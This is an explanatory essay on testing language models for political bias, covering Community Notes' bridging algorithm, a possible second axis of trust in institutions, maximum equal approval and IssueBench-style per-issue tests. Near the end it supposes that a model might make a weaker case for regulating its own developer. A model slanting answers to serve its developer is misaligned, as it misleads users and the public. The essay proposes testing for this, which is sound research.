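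Promptfoo found that ratings from four judge models correlated at 0.92 or higher. The judges therefore used the scale in similar ways, but the scale may not make sense for every issue. The correlation also covers all the statements, so the judges could disagree about a few dozen statements on drugs or policing without lowering it much.

The averages hid opposing positions. Grok 4 averaged 0.655 and Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.646, so they looked almost equally left-wing. But 67.9% of Grok's answers were near either end of the scale, compared with 38.7% of Claude's. Grok strongly agreed that corporate taxes should be lower, which scored 0, and that companies should share their profits with workers, which scored 1. Those two answers average 0.5, which Promptfoo calls the true political centre.

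Promptfoo acknowledges that forcing models to take sides may have made Grok look more extreme and that its questions mainly reflect American and European politics. It does not list combining conservatives and libertarians as a limitation.

### The case for testing left and right

Left-right tests do cover the disputes that users complain about most, and the complaints have some basis. A team from Stanford and Dartmouth showed Americans anonymous answers from 24 language models to questions on 30 prominent political topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings by 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw a left-leaning slant in almost every model's answers, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

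A developer with limited time could reasonably deal with the slant on these 18 questions before looking for one on surveillance. The slant was widespread, and supporters of both parties recognised it. There was a partial remedy, since people, particularly Republicans, saw less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral. Left-right scores also let developers compare models and check whether a new version is better than the last, which would be harder with a separate score for every issue.

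This argument is a reason to test partisan issues first, but not to treat a good result as proof of neutrality in general. Adding five other topics to Anthropic's test would take only 45 more pairs, an increase of about 3%. Choosing the topics and their opposing sides would be harder.

The evidence about complaints is also incomplete, because the researchers asked people to judge partisan slant. Someone who thought a chatbot always defended the FBI's surveillance powers could have reported only whether its answers seemed to favour Democrats or Republicans.

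## A deployed system that judges agreement on one axis

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, selects which notes to publish by measuring agreement along a single axis. Human volunteers rate the notes, so it is not a test of a language model, but its hundreds of millions of ratings show what a one-axis rule can leave out in practice.

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. Volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X says a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that X had published only 12% of the notes that called a post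 misleading. AI accounts have also written notes since late 2025, but people rate these notes in the same way, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

### How bridging works

At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". Under such a rule, a large group of like-minded raters can get a one-sided note published. Twitter replaced the threshold with bridging, which selects content that people who usually disagree with each other rate as helpful.

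The software doesn't know anyone's politics, so it has to work out who usually disagrees from the ratings alone. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula it uses to predict how rater u will rate note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ

Here μ is the overall average, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is regardless of the rater's viewpoint. The rater's position is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ. Their product raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

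This model closely resembles the ideal point model for votes in Congress. The rater's position corresponds to a legislator's ideal point, and the note's position to a bill's discrimination. X publishes notes with a high iₙ, which is the part of a note's appeal that the raters' positions don't explain.

Suppose μ + iᵤ is 0.4 for everyone, and all the raters are at either −1 or +1.

| | iₙ | fₙ | Predicted rating at −1 | Predicted rating at +1 |
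|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Bridging note | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

If nine-tenths of the raters are at +1, the one-sided note gets an average rating of 0.90 and the bridging note gets 0.94. Both would pass a vote with an 84% threshold. But the original bridging rule required an iₙ of at least 0.40, so it would publish only the bridging note.

When the software estimates these numbers, it penalises large values of iₙ five times as heavily as large positions. It therefore uses viewpoint to explain as much of the ratings as it can before it treats a note as helpful in general.

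Bridging seems to work well along party lines. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that notes and contributors became less polarized after the change. In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, Democrats found the notes chosen by bridging about 3 points more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful. However, the survey measured broad appeal by comparing the parties, so it would have missed a divide within both parties, such as a note that appealed to people who trust health agencies but not to those who distrust them.

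### Why X uses one position per rater

Wojcik and colleagues had only 124,241 usable ratings, and half of the notes had ten or fewer, so a model that placed raters and notes on a second dimension could easily have fitted noise. Adding that dimension reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073 and made the results harder to interpret and reproduce. The team expected to add dimensions as the programme grew.

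By June 2026 there were more than 1,700 times as many usable ratings, but X still used one axis in each of its several versions of the formula, including those for particular topics and groups of users. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes a way to make the system harder to manipulate, and it also keeps one axis.

Some evidence suggests that one axis is a reasonable choice. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated the politics of X accounts from the legislators they followed and compared these estimates with the notes' positions on the axis. In the United States, about 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress were on one side of zero, and about 95% of those on posts by Democratic members were on the other. In all 13 countries they studied, the axis closely matched the main political divide, though in Japan and Brazil it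 also partly reflected attitudes towards elites. These results establish what the axis measures, but raters could still disagree in other ways.

### Evidence for a second axis

In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) looked for other kinds of disagreement by giving every rater and note two positions. They fitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters. To test the second position, they hid 2% of the ratings and predicted them from the rest.

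| Number of axes | Error in predicting hidden ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3771 |
| One | 0.3085 |
| Two | 0.2899 |
| Three | 0.2892 |

The second axis reduced the error by 6%, about a quarter of the improvement from the first, and the third barely reduced it further. These figures come from a smaller set of 55.7 million ratings, because X replaced the original file before Andreou and Sirivianos tested three axes on it. On the original ratings, the second axis reduced the error from 0.2936 to 0.2784.

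They also repeated the analysis after shuffling the ratings, while keeping the same set of notes for each person. A model with two axes then predicted the hidden ratings no better than a model with no axes. Yet each axis accounted for half of the variation in the notes' positions, so a researcher who looked only at that share would have mistaken noise for a second axis.

A second axis could also reflect the subject of the notes rather than the viewpoints of the raters. To check this, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions without the notes they had classed as about COVID or Ukraine. They kept those positions fixed, used half of the ratings on each excluded topic to place its notes, and predicted the other half.

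| Excluded topic | Error with no axis | Error with one axis | Error with two axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 |

On both topics, the second axis helped more than the first. When the researchers shuffled raters' positions on the second axis, the improvement disappeared. So people's ratings of notes about guns or climate, for example, help predict which COVID notes they will find helpful, even after accounting for the first axis. This is good evidence of a viewpoint that extends across issues.

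### Is the second axis trust in institutions?

Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis as left-right politics and the second as trust in institutions, such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets. They base this on where the topics fall. On average, notes about Ukraine and COVID were the furthest from the midpoint of the second axis, while notes about immigration were close to it. Disputes about COVID are often about whether to believe official experts, whereas disputes about immigration are more often between left and right. The link with attitudes to elites in Japan and Brazil also fits this reading.

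The evidence that a second axis exists is much stronger than the evidence that it measures trust in institutions, because nobody asked the raters how much they trusted institutions. The researchers sorted notes into ten topics using mostly English keywords, and 79% of notes matched no topic. Notes about elections divided raters almost entirely along the left-right axis. This is surprising if the second axis measures trust, because many arguments about elections are about whether to believe the officials who run them.

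None of the ten topics was surveillance, drugs or policing. The keywords for elections included "president" and "congress", so a note about a surveillance vote in Congress would probably have counted as an election note.

The test on COVID and Ukraine doesn't settle what the second axis means either. Its second axis had a correlation of only 0.26 with the second axis from the full data, and an equally strong one with the left-right axis. The choice of axes is also partly a convention, because rotating both together leaves the predictions unchanged. Andreou and Sirivianos chose the direction in which notes varied most as the first axis. It accounted for 57% of the variation and the second for 43%, so the axes may not separate politics neatly from trust.

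The second axis may also partly reflect distance from the political centre. If the far left and the far right both dislike certain notes, as they both dislike some bills in Congress, a second axis could appear without any shared distrust. Andreou and Sirivianos found only a weak relationship of this kind. Among active raters, a simple measure of distance from the centre and the rater's generosity together explained 9.6% of the variation on the second axis. Raters' region, country or language group explained 7.1%.

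### Anti-establishment views in surveys

Surveys provide separate evidence that distrust of those in power differs from left-right position. Uscinski, Enders and colleagues surveyed 2,000 US adults in 2019 for *American Politics in Two Dimensions* (2021). They asked about party, ideology and feelings towards the two parties, and whether people agreed with eight statements about elites, experts and secret power. They used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of questions whose answers are correlated. The numbers in the table show how closely answers to each question are related to each dimension.

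| Question or statement | Anti-establishment dimension | Left-right dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Party identity | −0.02 | 0.91 |
| Liberal or conservative identity | −0.03 | 0.72 |
| "Official government accounts of events cannot be trusted" | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Voters don't know who really runs the country | 0.72 | −0.04 |
| Ordinary people's opinions are worth more than those of experts and politicians | 0.38 | 0.17 |

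Distrust of official accounts was almost unrelated to being on the left or right. When the researchers allowed the two dimensions to correlate, the correlation was 0.07. They found the same two dimensions in a second survey in March 2020.

In that survey, anti-establishment views were associated with warmer feelings towards both Donald Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Between the least and most anti-establishment respondents, the predicted rating on a 100-point scale rose from 35 to 50 for Trump and from 44 to 55 for Sanders. Anti-establishment views had no clear relationship with feelings towards Joe Biden.

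The survey results resemble those from Community Notes in two ways. First, survey respondents formed two groups on the left-right dimension but clustered around the middle of the anti-establishment one. Active Community Notes raters also formed two groups on the first dimension and were spread continuously along the second. Second, COVID was related to both dimensions in each case. Uscinski and colleagues found that both dimensions helped predict the belief that people had exaggerated the threat from the virus to harm Trump. PsyPost's *Scientists uncover a psychological factor that explains support for QAnon* describes a later survey in which conspiracy beliefs about COVID were also strongly related to anti-establishment views.

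But the survey dimension may differ from the second axis in Community Notes. Half of the eight survey statements were about hidden control by a few people. A lawyer who distrusts the NSA's public statements because of what Snowden revealed might reject several of the survey statements. Uscinski and colleagues also measured left-right position by identity and feelings towards the parties, not by views on policy, and they don't suggest that there are exactly two dimensions.

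They argue that politicians can attach anti-establishment feeling to their own party, although their evidence is only suggestive. Something similar may have happened with surveillance and the "deep state", so a divide over trust could look partisan for a few years.

### What happens to notes that divide raters on the second axis

Andreou and Sirivianos took the 20% of notes that least divided left from right and sorted them into five groups by distance from the midpoint of the second axis. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, X had published 71.5% of the group nearest the midpoint but only 11.7% of the group furthest from it. The minimum matters because notes that divided raters on the second axis also received fewer ratings, which made publication less likely. Without the minimum, the shares were 45.8% and 2.7%.

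Andreou and Sirivianos show that X's use of only one axis is not why it rejects these notes. A hypothetical example with equal numbers of four kinds of rater helps explain this finding.

| Share who find the note helpful | Left, trusts institutions | Left, distrusts them | Right, trusts institutions | Right, distrusts them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre note | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Note that divides raters by trust | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

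Half of the left and half of the right find each note helpful, so a one-axis formula can't distinguish the notes. A two-axis formula distinguishes them by placing the second note far from the midpoint of the trust axis, but it still gives both notes the same general helpfulness, iₙ, which the publication rule depends on.

The real notes follow this pattern. With one axis, the average iₙ fell from 0.79 in the group of notes nearest the midpoint of the second axis to 0.58 in the group furthest from it. With two axes, it fell from 0.80 to 0.56. Switching to two axes would therefore not get the notes far from the midpoint published unless X also changed its rule. The one-axis formula does not capture that people at one end of the second axis find these notes helpful, and treats them as weakly polarized notes with less appeal. Some of them may in fact be worse notes.

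With this information, X could require agreement on both axes, which would be stricter than the current rule, or on just one, whichever it is, which would let through more notes that one side rejects. Andreou and Sirivianos don't recommend either option.

The current rule blocks notes that divide raters along left-right lines much more thoroughly than notes that divide them on the second axis. Among notes with at least 50 ratings, X published 9.5% of those that divided raters on the second axis but not the first, compared with 0.45% of those that divided them on the first but not the second. Other differences between the notes may explain part of this gap. But the gap suggests that a rule can block almost all partisan notes and still publish a fair number that only one side of another dispute finds helpful.

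These figures don't show which side benefits, because Andreou and Sirivianos grouped notes by distance from the midpoint, not by direction. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 21.3% of US notes citing professional fact-checkers were published, a higher rate than average. That could mean the system favours people who trust established sources, or that these notes have better evidence.

Contributors are volunteers, and the most active 10% cast 61.5% of the ratings, so both axes may describe committed note raters better than the public.

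### Could a model favour official sources and still score as neutral?

A language model that always accepted official accounts would side with people in both parties who trust institutions over those who don't. Its left-right score would depend on which institutions the questions involved. Accepting a health agency's advice on vaccines might count as left-wing, while accepting a border agency's account of an arrest might count as right-wing. On a mix of such questions, the model could score close to zero.

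Relying on official sources is often sensible. A health agency usually has better evidence about a vaccine than an anonymous poster does, and a model that gave them equal weight would mislead people. Relying on an institution's statements is harder to defend when the dispute is about the institution itself. If a user asks whether the FBI has stopped misusing its surveillance powers and the model only repeats the FBI's assurances, its answer favors the FBI in a way that a left-right test is unlikely to detect.

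*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that models defer to official sources. It examined how models choose between sources that contradict each other. The models tended to prefer government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals. When two newspapers disagreed, the models' choices depended on circulation. Replacing the circulation figures with article numbers removed this preference, so the models seem to respond to signs of a source's standing.

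Preferring a government source when two factual claims conflict is different from defending the government in a political argument. A model might accept an agency's figures and still write a strong case for limiting that agency's powers. No study appears to have measured both deference to official sources and left-right lean in the same models, so it is unknown whether any model that scores as neutral consistently favours people who trust institutions.

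## How a test could find the sides issue by issue

Test designers can ask people which side they take on each issue, then ask them whether an answer treats that side fairly. The designers then don't have to decide in advance that the sides are left and right, or people who trust institutions and people who don't. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) uses this idea to define neutrality, and calls his standard "maximum equal approval".

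### Maximum equal approval

People on each side of a controversial question read an answer and say whether it fairly represents their view alongside others. They don't have to agree with the answer or prefer it to one that takes their side. The best answer has the highest approval that all sides can reach together. The approval figures in this table are invented.

| Answer to a question about warrants | Approval among supporters of a warrant rule | Approval among opponents |
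|---|---|---|
| Argues for warrants | 85% | 20% |
| Declines to discuss the issue | 15% | 15% |
| Presents both cases well | 60% | 60% |

The second and third answers treat the two sides equally, but the third is much better for both sides. Nobody has to label any answer left or right. Stray writes that "the sides in an issue depend on what the issue is", and that an issue has as many sides as there are groups with major positions in the debate.

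He rejects two simpler standards. A chatbot that never changed anyone's mind would have to hide good arguments from users who hadn't heard them. A chatbot that stated only facts could still mislead people by choosing which facts to include. His own standard is closer to Wikipedia's neutrality policy, where the test is whether all the main participants in a dispute would accept that an article presents their views accurately.

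Stray and several colleagues later made the definition more precise in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Let s₁ and s₂ be the approval of an answer on the two sides. They first discard any answer if another one does better with one side and at least as well with the other. From those that remain, they choose the answer with the smallest

|s₁ − s₂|

The first step removes the refusal in the example, which would otherwise tie with the answer that presents both cases.

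Equal approval can reduce overall approval when one camp is small. Suppose that 95% of the public is in one camp and 5% in the other. One answer has 80% approval in the large camp and 30% in the small one, and another has 50% in both. A tester who follows the rule would choose the second answer, although its approval across the whole public is 50%, compared with 77.5% for the first. The researchers defend equal weight as a protection for minorities but accept that some testers may prefer to weight the camps by size.

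### What people on both sides approved of

They tested the definition on 20 disputed American issues with 7,434 participants. The questions came from real Reddit posts, some calm and some angry. Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote three answers as instructed, one for each side and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph.

Each participant gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The scores in the table run from 0 to 1 and measure how strongly people agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response".

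| Answer | Score from the more conservative side | Score from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

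The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues. On average, each side's approval of it was only about 0.06 lower than for an answer that argued entirely for that side. The drop was much larger on a few issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26% lower, apparently because many disliked any answer that included the other side.

GPT-5.4's usual answers pleased liberals more than conservatives, but when asked to argue for one side, it served both sides almost equally well. A test of only its usual answers, or only its requested arguments, would have missed one of these results.

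Grok's usual answers pleased the liberal side more on abortion and universal basic income, and the conservative side more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Its average scores still look almost perfectly balanced. To calculate the averages, the researchers had to label one side of every issue liberal and the other conservative, which let opposite slants cancel out again. The separate results for each issue avoid this.

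They also found one main left-right dimension in people's positions across issues, but views on the death penalty and labour unions were only loosely related to it. This evidence is fairly weak because each person answered only four of the 20 questions. If the software assigned issues evenly, only about 235 people answered any given pair.

The study also provides little evidence about individual answers, because each one received about 19 ratings, or roughly nine from each side if the camps were equal. The results are more reliable for a model's ten answers on an issue taken together.

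### Issues from real conversations

The researchers picked their 20 issues by hand, and none concerns surveillance, drugs or AI. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) instead drew the issues in *IssueBench* from what users write to chatbots. They collected 1.77 million opening messages from five sets of real conversations, used GPT-4 to find about 32,000 related to politics, and used software to group similar messages. After removing spam and other unsuitable groups, they had 212 issues, including marijuana legalisation, AI regulation, the death penalty, cryptocurrency rules and the ethics of military drones.

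They also turned users' writing requests into 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about [issue]". For the main tests, they gave ten models 1,000 of these templates for every issue. A grader model then labelled each response on a five-step scale from entirely positive to entirely negative about the issue, with a separate label for refusals.

Every model gave most of its texts the same label, sometimes "neutral", on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o mini, for example, was consistently neutral on 69 issues and consistently positive or negative on 111. Some of those 111 issues are not controversial, such as domestic violence, on which few people want a chatbot to be even-handed.

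The clearest result on a cross-cutting issue is on the death penalty. Röttger and colleagues compared the models with volunteers on a voting website, using a scale from −1 (all opposed) to +1 (all in favour). Democrats scored −0.04, an almost even split, while the models scored between −0.51 and −0.47. A model with that slant sides with about half of these Democrats against the other half. The volunteers may not represent voters in general, and a share of texts is not quite the same as a share of votes. Röttger and colleagues don't discuss how the models wrote about marijuana or AI regulation, but they have released the materials others would need to find out.

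A default slant also seems to affect the help users get. The more often models wrote purely positive texts about an issue by default, the less often they wrote purely negative ones when a user wanted them (a correlation of −0.58 across issues).

Ranking the ten models against each other would reveal little because their slants were very similar. If every model opposes the death penalty to about the same degree, none of them stands out, so a tester needs to compare them with people.

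Models may be less consistent on other questions. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested them on major social issues open to serious debate. The models rarely claimed to be neutral and often gave incoherent answers, so a tester shouldn't infer a position from one or two replies.

### Choosing an issue and measuring the effect of party

Researchers could combine Stray's standard with the IssueBench method to find cross-cutting issues and test models on them. AI regulation is a useful example because AI developers have a stake in it.

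A tester could begin with issues that users often raise, then add ones that matter to the public or divide both parties in a legislature. Usage data alone would miss some issues. Röttger and colleagues required at least 15 similar messages to form a group, and their software left 39% of the political messages ungrouped. Anthropic's and OpenAI's topic lists could also supply issues.

A tester can require every issue on the list to meet the same two conditions. Enough people must ask or care about it, and they must still disagree about it when surveyed again. The list doesn't need an axis for each issue, so the objection that the number of possible axes has no limit doesn't apply to it. A tester who did want to add an axis could check whether it improves predictions of answers that were held back.

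AI regulation easily meets the condition on interest. It is one of the 212 issues in IssueBench, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that disputes over data centres featured in major races before the 2026 midterms. In a poll it describes, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

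The next step is to measure how much knowing a person's party helps predict their answer. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), Labow reports that majorities of both parties said "too fast". The best guess is therefore "too fast" for Democrats and Republicans alike, so knowing a person's party doesn't reduce the number of wrong guesses, as with the House vote on the Civil Rights Act. There could still be a party gap, since one majority may be larger than the other.

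Whether a survey finds two sides on AI regulation depends on the question. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, so that question has no large opposing side. The question about pace divides people, but it isn't about regulation, since someone may think AI is moving too fast and still not want the government to intervene.

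For each of their 20 issues, Stray and his colleagues searched past surveys for a question that captured the main disagreement. On guns, they compared three common wordings and chose one that sets gun control against gun rights. A tester could similarly ask, "Should the government make AI companies slow down until safety rules are in place?" The tester would have to run a new survey, record people's answers and parties, and ask them the same question again a few months later.

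### Finding the camps

The debate over slowing AI may have more than two sides. Some people may want a slowdown because they fear losing control of AI, and others because they fear for their jobs. Opponents may worry about falling behind China, as President Trump does, or may distrust government rules in general. A survey with several questions could show which of these views go together. Software can then group people with similar answers, much as Community Notes uses people's ratings to infer who usually disagrees.

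Small camps may claim as much space as large ones. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) describes one approach, "reasonable pluralism", in which an answer includes every reasonable viewpoint. Somebody then has to decide which viewpoints are reasonable. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* suggests a rule that counts people instead. If a test has room for k positions, any group with similar views is guaranteed representation if its share of the population is at least

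1/k

In a test with room for four positions, a group needs 25% to qualify. If each answer to the question about pace counted as a camp, the 27% who think the pace is about right would qualify. The 8% who think it is too slow would qualify only in a test with room for 13 positions. Stray thinks a test can handle perhaps three to five groups, so the tester might combine these two groups if both oppose a slowdown.

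The limit is meant for the test and need not apply in every conversation. Stray suggests that a chatbot could leave the flat-earth view out of most answers about the shape of the earth, but should address it when the user believes it.

Counting people can also treat a factual error as a legitimate opinion. If a third of the public believed something false about AI, the rule would count that belief as a side. The 20-issue study mostly avoided this problem by asking about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, rather than facts, such as whether the climate is changing. The researchers expect people to reject misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they haven't tested this. A safer procedure would check factual claims separately and fail an answer that gets them wrong, however many people approve of it. For example, whether an AI system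 caused a particular accident is a factual question, but whether the accident justifies a slowdown depends partly on values.

### Writing requests for each side

Once the tester knows the camps, they can write pairs of requests, one from each camp. One might be for a letter urging a senator to support a slowdown, and the other for a letter urging the senator to oppose it. The tester could use the IssueBench templates to make the requests varied and realistic. If the survey finds a third camp, such as people who want protection for workers but don't mind the pace, the test needs requests from that camp too.

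*VAL-Bench* (2025) shows that software can produce many opposing prompts from controversies described on Wikipedia. But its score would not suit a bias test, because it measures whether a model takes a consistent position when the framing changes. A model that always opposed AI regulation could score well.

On AI regulation, a test should also check how a model treats its own developer. A tester could ask both Claude and ChatGPT to argue for stricter rules on Anthropic, and then for stricter rules on OpenAI. If each model made a weaker case against its own developer, the difference would be hard to explain by the facts about either company.

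A developer's interests may not always favour weaker rules, since a company might want rules that its rivals would find harder to meet. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of some AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. The closest result in IssueBench is that GPT-4o mini was overwhelmingly neutral about "the societal impact of AI". This doesn't settle whether models have a slant on AI regulation, because a model could describe AI's effects neutrally and still argue against regulating it.

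### Choosing the judges and paying them

Grader models are cheap, but they may favor one side. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that on questions without a consensus, models gave balanced replies when answering but often took definite positions when judging other answers, even on whether it is better to watch sports on television.

Using another company's model as the grader usually reduces the risk of shared bias. This helps less on AI regulation, because every company that makes a leading model has a stake in the outcome. People from each side should therefore judge at least some of the answers.

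For a neutral question, judges can say whether the text fairly represents their view, which is Stray's question. For a pair of requests, they can say which of the two texts makes the stronger case. People with strong views tend to see even balanced coverage as biased against them, so the test needs equal numbers of judges from each camp, recruited by their position on the issue. Quotas of liberals and conservatives, which the 20-issue study used, could produce very unequal camps on a cross-cutting issue.

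That study paid participants $2.25 to $3.00 for reviewing four answers, or up to 75 cents an answer. It raised the rate because conservatives were harder to recruit. At 75 cents, having five people from each of two camps read both answers in 100 pairs would cost

100 × 2 × 10 × $0.75 = $1,500

for each issue and model. For 20 issues, the total is $30,000 per model, plus the recruitment platform's fees and the survey that finds the camps. People could instead judge 20 pairs per issue and a grader model the rest, which would reduce the cost to $6,000. The tester would then have to check that the grader agreed with both camps on the shared pairs.

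### How many pairs an issue needs

The nine pairs per topic in Anthropic's test are too few to measure a weak slant. If p is the share of n pairs that a model handles even-handedly, one standard formula for a 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96.

| Even-handed pairs | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 9 | 78% | 45% to 94% |
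| 78 of 100 | 78% | 69% to 85% |
| 195 of 250 | 78% | 72% to 83% |

With nine pairs, a model that handles fewer than half of all such requests fairly could get the same result as one that handles more than nine in ten fairly. With 100 pairs, the tester can be reasonably confident that the model has a problem. Röttger and colleagues found that about 250 templates gave nearly the same results for an issue as 1,000, so using more than 250 would probably add little.

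The formula holds only if the pairs are independent. If all 100 describe the slowdown in the same words, one awkward phrase could affect every answer, and the true uncertainty would be larger. So the tester should vary the description of the issue as well as the type of text.

A test with 100 pairs on each of 20 issues would need 2,000 pairs, about one and a half times as many as Anthropic's whole test. Most of the cost comes from the human judges, so running the models would not be much of an obstacle.

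A low score may not mean the model favours a camp. Suppose it fails 22 of 100 pairs on AI regulation. If the argument for a slowdown is better in 11 of them and worse in 11, the model is inconsistent but not slanted. If the same side has the better argument in 18 of the 22, luck is an unlikely explanation, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.4% of the time.

### Reporting the worst result as well as the average

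If a model scores 98% on 19 issues and 78% on AI regulation, its average is still 97%. Testers should therefore report the score for each issue, which side the failures favoured, and the worst score alongside the average.

Anthropic warns that the more dimensions of even-handedness a test considers, the less likely any model is to pass. Its example concerns the form of an answer, such as where the word "although" appears, but adding issues has a similar effect if a model must pass on all of them. Suppose a model's true rate of even-handedness is 95% on each of 20 issues. With nine pairs per issue, there is a 77% chance that its lowest score on any issue will be 7 out of 9 or lower. With 100 pairs per issue, there is a 73% chance that its lowest score will be 91% or lower.

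The tester should therefore compare the worst score with what luck alone would produce. For this model, a worst score of 91% over 100 pairs would be unremarkable, but 78% would be strong evidence of a real weakness. The test also doesn't need a single pass mark. Stanford HAI quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz as saying that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and separate scores with intervals can show how far a model falls short on each issue.

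The survey used to define the camps will also go out of date, as the shifts on marijuana and Section 702 within about two years suggest. The issue of slowing down AI could change just as quickly if one party adopted the cause. The tester could still use the requests for and against a slowdown, but would need new figures on how much of the disagreement party explains.
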